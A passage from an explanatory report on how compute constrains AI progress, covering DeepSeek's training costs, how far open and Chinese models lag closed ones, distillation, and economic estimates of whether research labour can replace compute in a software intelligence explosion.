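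The $5.576 million excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and all the trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. DeepSeek had already tested its attention and expert designs on a previous model, DeepSeek-V2. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training also exclude the compute used to create a model of the R1 series, whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3. If V3's training took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at MiniMax or OpenAI, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million, and higher if it also had to cover DeepSeek's other releases. Meta's figure excludes experiments too, so the elevenfold ratio fairly compares the final runs but not the models' development costs.

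DeepSeek's V3 is strong evidence that a company can waste compute. Google researchers had published a mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, so Meta did not need more chips to find the idea. V3 is weaker evidence that compute did not constrain DeepSeek, which worked on communication and memory because it was short of both. The Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes the efficiency of Chinese models partly to the chip restrictions.

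### How far behind the open models are

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open models lag behind closed ones. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis whose scale stays the same over time, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open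 model appears.

Epoch AI estimates a lag about twice as long for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that uses only cybersecurity tests. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the best open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading models had reached 171 by then. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

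Some other estimates are lower than these, and some are higher. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averaged the lag on the general index from January to May. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the cybersecurity lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Håvard Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions or on questions much like them.

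The choice of test affected the ranking of Kimi K3, which preceded K3.1 Pro. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that the model came second on the Vals AI index at its release in July, but @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports that it came tenth on a second version of that index. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the comparison, wrote in Import AI (2026) that he also noticed some brittleness in the model.

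### What a lag is worth in compute

It is hard to judge whether a lag of a few months is short without knowing what a tenfold shortage of compute should cause. A rough calculation is possible with figures from earlier sections. Training compute at the frontier grows about 4.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given result about tenfold a year. Together they act like a 42-fold yearly increase in compute. A company with the same methods as the leaders but a tenth of their compute would then trail by

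ln(10) ÷ ln(42) = 0.62 years

or a little over seven months. If methods improve only threefold a year, the lag would be about eleven months. The same formula, turned round, converts a measured lag into a gap in compute.

| Measured lag | Gap if methods improve 10× a year | Gap if methods improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5× | 1.9× |
| 4 months | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| 6.5 months | 7.6× | 3.9× |
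| 9 months | 16.5× | 6.7× |

Assuming the faster rate, a lag of four months means that the Chinese companies performed as though their compute shortage were 3.5× instead of tenfold, so they made up for much of it by some means other than their own compute. A lag of nine months means that they made up for none of it. The lags on public and private tests therefore support opposite conclusions. Assuming the slower rate, they made up for some of the shortage on every measure.

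The calculation treats the tenfold gap in spending as a tenfold gap in training compute, which may overstate the difference for some companies. It also assumes that the gap has been steady. Epoch AI guesses that it has, and that this is why the gap in capabilities hasn't changed much either. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert writes that he had expected closed models to extend their lead in late 2025 and early 2026 because their developers had more compute for training and research, but they didn't. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

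### Inventing, copying and distilling

An Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho considers three ways a company can make up for having less compute: inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods, and training on its rivals' outputs. Each one closes the gap only if it helps companies with less compute more than those with more. If a method doubles every company's efficiency, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute remains at the same relative disadvantage.

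Poorer companies have a reason to gamble on unusual designs, because a failed run costs them less than it costs a company whose runs are many times larger. DeepSeek, for example, developed an original attention design and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. But inventing takes experiments, which need compute, and some inventions save more at a larger scale. Richer companies can also hire away good researchers. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho thinks the richer companies probably innovate faster, and points out that Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

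Those examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The experiments that introduced the Transformer were small, and Ho concedes that its inventors may not have needed much compute. They may have worked at Google for the pay or the colleagues. In that case, companies with more compute would produce more inventions, but not because of the compute.

Copying is faster than inventing because a company that knows something is possible can put all its effort into one approach. A small academic team came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half as much training compute. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses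 that o1 took ten times as much. Ho has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Richer companies can copy too, and more easily when the poorer company publishes its model. Copies also come late, because even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the leaders would make further progress in that time. Copying has not removed the need for experiments either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs.

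Training on a rival's outputs is the only one of the three that clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no better model to learn from. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude on a large scale, and attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. Epoch AI uses a more cautious figure of at least 10 million. At roughly 10,000 tokens each, 10 million exchanges would contain about 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into smaller models.

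The outputs would have cost little compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Even if all 100 billion tokens had been charged at $25 per million, a typical price for output from Claude's Opus models, the total would have been $2.5 million. The count of exchanges comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in attributing its rivals' success to its own models, but far fewer exchanges would still have been useful.

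### Why distillation is not the whole story

The benefit of distillation varies a lot between tests. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, Epoch AI found that the distilled models reached their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute than they would have needed without distillation. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the reduction was only severalfold. There is little evidence about broad abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it probably accounts for only some of the gain.

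The student model also has to be large enough. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, while the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A company that wants to match a frontier model this way still has to pay for a large base model. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was expensive to train.

Lambert argues that a model usually learns to reason across many kinds of task through large-scale reinforcement learning, not distillation alone. A company therefore has to build the training environments and run the training itself, no matter how many model outputs it has collected. In Interconnects, he attributes K3's success to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, architecture, tools and environments, and R1's to DeepSeek being extremely quick to switch to reasoning models.

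The accused companies also did not always outperform the others. Z.ai was not one of the three companies in Anthropic's complaint, yet it made the best open model for cybersecurity. MiniMax was one of the three, but in late November *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed four Chinese models in the top 30 on Arena, a ranking based on users' blind votes, and none was from MiniMax. This is weak evidence, because Z.ai may have used Claude's outputs without Anthropic noticing, or learned from other models.

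Overall, Ho guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. That fits fairly well with the lag of three or four months in the table above, but poorly with a lag of nine months.

### What Chinese developers say about compute

Chinese developers have mostly said that compute holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem, and that money never had been. DeepSeek's report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to its smaller training compute and proposes more pre-training to fix this.

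In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that Alibaba was short of compute for experiments in particular. He said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own just to meet demand. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as warning that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

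These people had reasons to stress the shortage, since they wanted chips, investment or government support. The shortage is also a convenient excuse for a weaker model. Still, DeepSeek's explanation is specific enough to test, and it fits the phi models' weakness in factual knowledge.

### Richer companies that trailed

If compute decided everything, the companies with the most would have the best models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving users. The table compares these estimates with rankings from Epoch AI's capabilities index in October 2026, as reported by Mantell and Stewart, and with Arena's overall ranking for 16–22 November.

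| Developer | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Likely range | Best index score given | Best place on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 169 | outside the top ten |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 166 | 1st |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 169 | 5th |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | – | 4th |
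| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | – | outside the top ten |

The order by compute doesn't match the Arena ranking or the index, which also differ from each other. OpenAI tied with Anthropic for first place on the index but is not in the top ten on Arena, which measures which answers people prefer. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Google had about as much compute as OpenAI, yet it was further from the frontier from February until the release of Gemini 4 Argon in October.

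This weakens the compute account less than it seems to. At a 42-fold yearly increase in effective compute, the 2.8-fold difference between OpenAI and SpaceXAI equals a little over three months of growth. A badly chosen method or a delayed release could easily outweigh that. Compute can therefore explain why no company with a tenth of the leaders' budget leads overall, even if it explains little about how the leaders rank.

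Meta is a less extreme example of falling behind with more compute than its reputation suggests. The parent company owns an enormous number of chips, but many of them serve other AI applications, and its AI laboratory probably used slightly less compute than Anthropic. Meta's clearest failure to turn compute into results came earlier, when DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 with an eleventh of the chip-hours. In 2025 Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

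Meta then invested about $14 billion in the data supplier Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory, and hired researchers from its rivals at very high pay. Muse Wonder, which it introduced in October 2026, reached fourth place on Arena, though a ranking by users' preferences may overstate how far Meta has caught up in ability. The recovery could be explained by management, talent or data, but Meta changed all three together while the industry's compute was also growing fast, so nobody outside the company can tell which change mattered most.

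xAI may have used too little compute for experiments. Its Grok 4 performed about as well as GPT-5 but took roughly five times as much training compute, and Epoch AI considers both Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficient for their size. Yet by the end of 2025 xAI had only about a third of OpenAI's total compute. It seems to have put an unusually large share into final training runs, which left relatively little for experiments on how to use those runs well. That would support the view that experiment compute matters more than the size of the final run. However, xAI has not published how it divides its compute, and the inefficiency could also be due to a less experienced team.

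SpaceX, which now owns the laboratory, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. This may mean that more compute was not what SpaceXAI's researchers needed most, perhaps because they could not turn the extra chips into enough progress. But a company may also rent out chips because it needs the money.

Amazon, one of the largest cloud providers, may be another example. Its open model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was at the level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. By Raschka's measure, it was about three months behind Moonshot's model. Amazon rents much of its compute to customers, including Anthropic, so its model developers may have had far less than the company's size suggests.

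### The compute needed to follow and to lead

A company that follows a leader can skip much of the search for methods. In the example from the first section, each idea has a 2% chance of working and takes 10 units of compute to test. A leader needs 50 tests on average, or 500 units, to find one that works. A follower that knows which idea succeeded might need five attempts, or 50 units, to fill in the missing details. With these invented numbers, following takes a tenth of the compute, which would by itself offset a tenfold shortage. Real followers save less, because they learn about successes late and seldom learn about all the failures.

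This distinction explains how DeepSeek could come close to OpenAI, and why that doesn't show that OpenAI used more compute than it needed. DeepSeek avoided some of the compute OpenAI had used to find out that reinforcement learning on reasoning traces worked, because it could already see that it did. Chinese companies also learn from each other's experiments, as when Z.ai used Muon after Moonshot had shown how to scale it.

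Companies that are behind overall can still lead in narrow areas. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena's front-end programming leaderboard when it came out in July 2026, ahead of every American model. By late November it had fallen to 22nd, and the top Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, was ninth. On Raschka's broader measure, all the major open models he lists were at least two months behind when they came out.

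A forecast from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, would be a good test of whether followers can overtake leaders. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured in human working time. Open models were 4.4 months behind, but the length of the tasks they could complete doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. If followers depend on leaders for methods and training data, their progress should instead slow to the leaders' pace as they get close.

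The real lag may also be longer than the public one, because Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Followers cannot train on the outputs of private models. If the leaders hold back more of their best models and the lag widens, the increase would indicate how much followers had relied on the leaders' outputs.

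## Economic estimates of how far research labour can replace compute

DeepSeek's engineers got as much work out of each hour on a restricted chip as Meta's engineers got out of an hour on a better one. In economic terms, they replaced some compute with labour. How far labour can replace compute matters more now that AI agents do research, because agents could increase the supply of research labour much faster than anyone can build data centres. Research could speed up enormously if the replacement is easy, but otherwise most of the new researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish.

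### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe this trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Each is measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. The weight α is the importance of compute at the starting point. With α = 0.5, 1% more compute speeds up research by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour. The number ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and it gives the elasticity of substitution, σ:

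σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

If ρ is negative, extra labour can speed up progress only up to a limit. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows indefinitely, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, this limit is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so even unlimited research labour could only double the pace. The table gives the speed-up for several values of ρ, with α = 0.5 throughout.

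| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3× | 3.3× | 3.8× | 4× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the rows differ by less than a factor of two, so a company could hire rapidly for years without learning which row applies to it. The ceilings are also sensitive to α, the weight of compute in AI research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts α at about two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to under 8.

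### Two answers from one dataset

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. If a company minimises its costs, it buys more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The strength of this response gives σ:

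ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The estimate used the number of employees, the average wage and the price of compute. On this evidence, labour replaces compute easily, and a fixed amount of compute puts no ceiling on research output.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments of a certain size and not just compute. A near-frontier experiment is one large enough to be informative about the biggest models of the day. A company can run this many:

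E = x × K ÷ T

T is the compute used for training, and x adjusts for how much can be learned from smaller runs. If K equals T and only full-sized experiments are informative, the company can run one experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are good enough, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand. With E in place of K, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

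An invented example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose that over some period wages double, the price of a FLOP falls tenfold, and both the largest training run and the compute per employee grow 1,000-fold. Wages have then risen 20-fold relative to the price of compute, and the company uses 1,000 times as much compute per employee, so σ is ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20), or about 2.3. Now measure compute in frontier-sized experiments instead of FLOP. Each experiment costs 100 times as much as before, a 50-fold increase relative to wages, but the company still runs the same number per employee, so it has not replaced any with labour and σ is 0.

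The data provide little basis for choosing between these accounts, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute at 1 to 3 in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The level of the ratio doesn't affect the estimates, but any change in it over time would. Fixing the ratio keeps K ÷ T constant, so the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption and only the headcount changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

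The first estimate has problems too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which makes labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. With α = 0.5, it implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times the present pace, which might be too high to matter in practice.

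Evidence about individual methods is more informative than data from 27 company-years. Researchers first saw the value of the Transformer and Muon in small runs, so x is large for methods like these. For reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, DeepSeek's failures with its smaller models suggest that x is much closer to 1, at least for a company that has to train its own base model. Labour can also change x. If AI researchers learn to predict large runs from ever smaller ones, they can run more useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which in effect assumes that AI researchers will be no better than human researchers at making these predictions.

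### What the elasticity means for an intelligence explosion

Much of the interest in σ comes from the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software provides more and better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without any new hardware. In the model by Whitfill and Wu, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, θ is a constant, and F is research effort, calculated from compute and labour with the production function above. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and φ is below 1 if each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Once AI can do the research, labour grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

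If σ is above 1, effort keeps growing with labour, and an explosion requires φ + λ > 1. If σ equals 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), it requires φ + (1 − α) × λ > 1. If σ is below 1, effort hits its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

A small change in how one treats compute can therefore change the forecast a lot. Researchers often summarise the first condition with the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ (1 − φ), and progress accelerates if r is above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times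 faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But those estimates cover only labour, and Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for compute, with a weight of two-thirds in the Cobb-Douglas case, cuts the returns about threefold. r would then be roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, say there is mixed evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck. They think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, which nobody has established.

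### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that compute would probably not stop such an explosion in its early stages. He was replying to Epoch AI, which had cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with α = 0.5, a ceiling of about six times the present pace. Davidson had heard that estimates of ρ for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, so he had to explain why AI research should be different.

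Some of his reasons concern the estimates themselves. Economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their studies measure what happens when a firm gets more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to suit the inputs they have. Reorganising might take a factory years but fast-thinking AI researchers only days or weeks.

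His other reasons are specific to AI. More efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips, so an explosion would increase both inputs. Researchers could also switch to work that needs little compute, such as better software around an existing model. Only one such route has to succeed, whereas the production function makes every kind of progress depend on the scarcer input. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather unlikely, because abundant labour could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the process.

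He concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the value of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown by around five orders of magnitude. He defined an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware, and put the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%.

Davidson's case relies heavily on the argument about ceilings, which is close to circular. He infers ρ from his judgement of how fast research could possibly go, but ρ was supposed to be used to estimate that speed. He drew on conversations with AI researchers, but nobody has seen a laboratory with a thousand times the usual labour. The argument about efficient algorithms is also weaker if the experiments that matter are those near the frontier. An algorithm that halves the compute for an experiment also makes the next frontier run twice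 as effective, so the number of experiments near the new frontier doesn't change.

Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments are now run near the frontier. But the number may not have fallen within each company. A reader of his post pointed out that a company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend half of that on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run. Davidson said he was not confident how the number had changed within companies.

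Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the simple version of the formula by considering what happens when compute grows faster than labour. The formula is symmetric, so if extra labour soon becomes useless without more compute, extra compute should soon become useless without more labour. Yet he estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and labour by only three or four. If the two were in balance at the start, labour grew 1,000-fold and ρ is −0.4, then increasing compute 100 million-fold instead of 100,000-fold would have sped up research by only about 40%. Companies would have been unlikely to keep buying chips for research for so small a gain.

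Davidson found this a convincing argument that ρ is above −0.2 in the simple version. But he noted that it is much weaker if the second input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by many orders of magnitude. A company would then have to buy far more compute every year just to keep that number constant, and the leading companies do roughly this.

### What researchers expected

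Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced each person at their company. Labour would increase 900-fold, while compute for experiments and training would continue to grow at its usual rate.

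Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of jobs waiting for compute. But they expected abundant labour to make small experiments much faster, because coding them takes longer than running them. Big experiments would speed up less, since researchers usually fix the bugs in smaller trials first. One researcher doubted that many small experiments could replace large ones, since training on human feedback, for example, might not improve GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-4.

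The researchers' estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. With 900 times the labour and α = 0.5, a 2-fold speed-up corresponds to ρ = −1 and a 20-fold speed-up to about −0.07, so their estimates cover nearly the whole disputed range. They agreed that compute would be the main constraint but disagreed about whether it would be severe.

Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also predate capable coding agents, so the interviewees were guessing about a situation none of them had experienced even in part.

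### Slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by considering the effect of less labour instead of more. It compares three imaginary companies that have the same total compute but very different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
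| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | A mixture, as at a fast-growing company | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The essay compares SlowCorp, which has a week to do research, with NormalCorp, which has a year, and AutomatedCorp, whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people and so experience a year as 50. Most readers will probably expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. The essay suggests that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match SlowCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so by symmetry it should speed up progress at least 10 times, and the essay's best guess is about 20. Anyone who expects a small speed-up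 has to explain why extra labour would stop being useful at just the level that human companies happen to have.

The production function provides one possible explanation. With ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, cutting labour 100-fold slows research about 26-fold, while raising it 100-fold speeds research up only about fourfold. The asymmetry appears because the two inputs start in balance, and companies have a reason to keep them there, since they can move money between salaries and chips. The essay argues that this probably matters little, because companies cannot simply buy faster or much better people, and compute has already varied by more than seven orders of magnitude without either input becoming useless. Davidson, who otherwise favours the idea of fast progress, thinks the balance is real, because companies pay very high salaries and researchers still ask for more compute.

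SlowCorp may also be slow for reasons that don't apply to AutomatedCorp. People need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, and a week is short for that. The essay concedes this and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks.

Critics also raised the need for near-frontier experiments, asking whether a laboratory could have developed tool use or reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2. If it could not, AutomatedCorp's 200,000 excellent researchers would soon run out of useful experiments. One reply is that AutomatedCorp could plan for a final training run of about 10^25 FLOP, a thousandth of what would otherwise be possible, and do all its research near that size. The smaller run would set the company back by the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could recover in a few months if it moved 20 times as fast.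 This reply works only if models of that size are good enough for the methods the company hopes to find.

### How the choice shapes forecasts

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which experiment compute is the only input to research. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, which improves at a rate that depends on experiment compute and on how hard new ideas are to find. Because both the horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown exponentially for years, the paper derives that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would too.

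They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, agents with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is seven years. The dates are probably too late, because the forecast starts from a task horizon that doubles every seven months and the more recent trend for closed models is faster. The delay, which is the more interesting result, comes from leaving labour out of the forecast.

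As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The horizon grew with training compute roughly as they had predicted. This supports their assumption about training but doesn't test the one about research, because each family used a single set of algorithms. In an appendix, they add human labour in the Cobb-Douglas form. If labour slows with compute, the forecast stays the same. If compute growth halves but AI agents keep labour growing as before, algorithmic progress slows by a quarter instead of a half, assuming that labour and compute have equal weight and had been growing at the same rate. They acknowledge that their model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption.

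Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* takes nearly the opposite approach, holding compute for experiments constant while AI labour grows in proportion to software quality, so labour drives all the acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves experiment compute to future research. Its conditions for an explosion concern only whether AI labour can replace human labour, so a shortage of experiments could prevent one even if they are met.

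AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but further gains in coding help less as compute runs short. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can make up for a fixed supply of chips. The forecasters, who also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, therefore expect any intelligence explosion to depend mainly on taste. In the model, progress accelerates if AI taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months of full automation, while in others progress stalls until more compute is available.

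### Capping compute for capabilities research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 18 November 2026), by two members of the same group, proposes slowing AI progress by limiting the share of compute that AI companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

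The cap covers compute used to run experiments, produce training data, train more capable models, and run AI systems that help with any of these. This breadth makes the estimate less sensitive to σ than one might expect. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. The table shows how much this would slow research, depending on the production function, with α = 0.5.

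| Elasticity of substitution | Labour stays the same | Labour also falls 4.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.8× slower | 4.3× slower |
| 1 | 2.1× slower | 4.3× slower |
| 0.5 | 2.6× slower | 4.3× slower |
| 0 | 4.3× slower | 4.3× slower |

The left-hand column applies if people do the research. If AI agents do it and run on the capped compute, labour falls along with experiments, so the elasticity no longer affects the estimate. The estimate then depends on other assumptions, above all that companies obey the cap and cannot make the remaining compute much more productive. If a company shrinks its largest training run by the same factor as its experiments, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, and the cap would hold it back mainly by making its models smaller.

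ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* predicts that such limits would set American companies back less than people might think, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. A 4.3-fold cut in training compute would delay them by about five to seven months, according to the conversion used above for Chinese companies, provided that methods keep improving at the usual rate. The delay would reach a full year only if the cap also slowed research.

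### How to measure it

The most direct test would be an experiment on researchers, and Ho and Whitfill propose that AI companies randomly assign compute budgets to their research. If teams with half the usual compute made nearly as much progress, that would suggest labour can replace compute well. But such a trial would cover only modest changes in the ratio of compute to labour, and the table of ceilings shows that these reveal little about a thousandfold change. Giving some teams far more AI agents than others, with the same chips, would be a closer test.

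Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. In the meantime, they estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, and it is rising. This estimate is based on reported gains in engineers' output, so it may overstate the effect on research if engineers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

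## AI agents as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026

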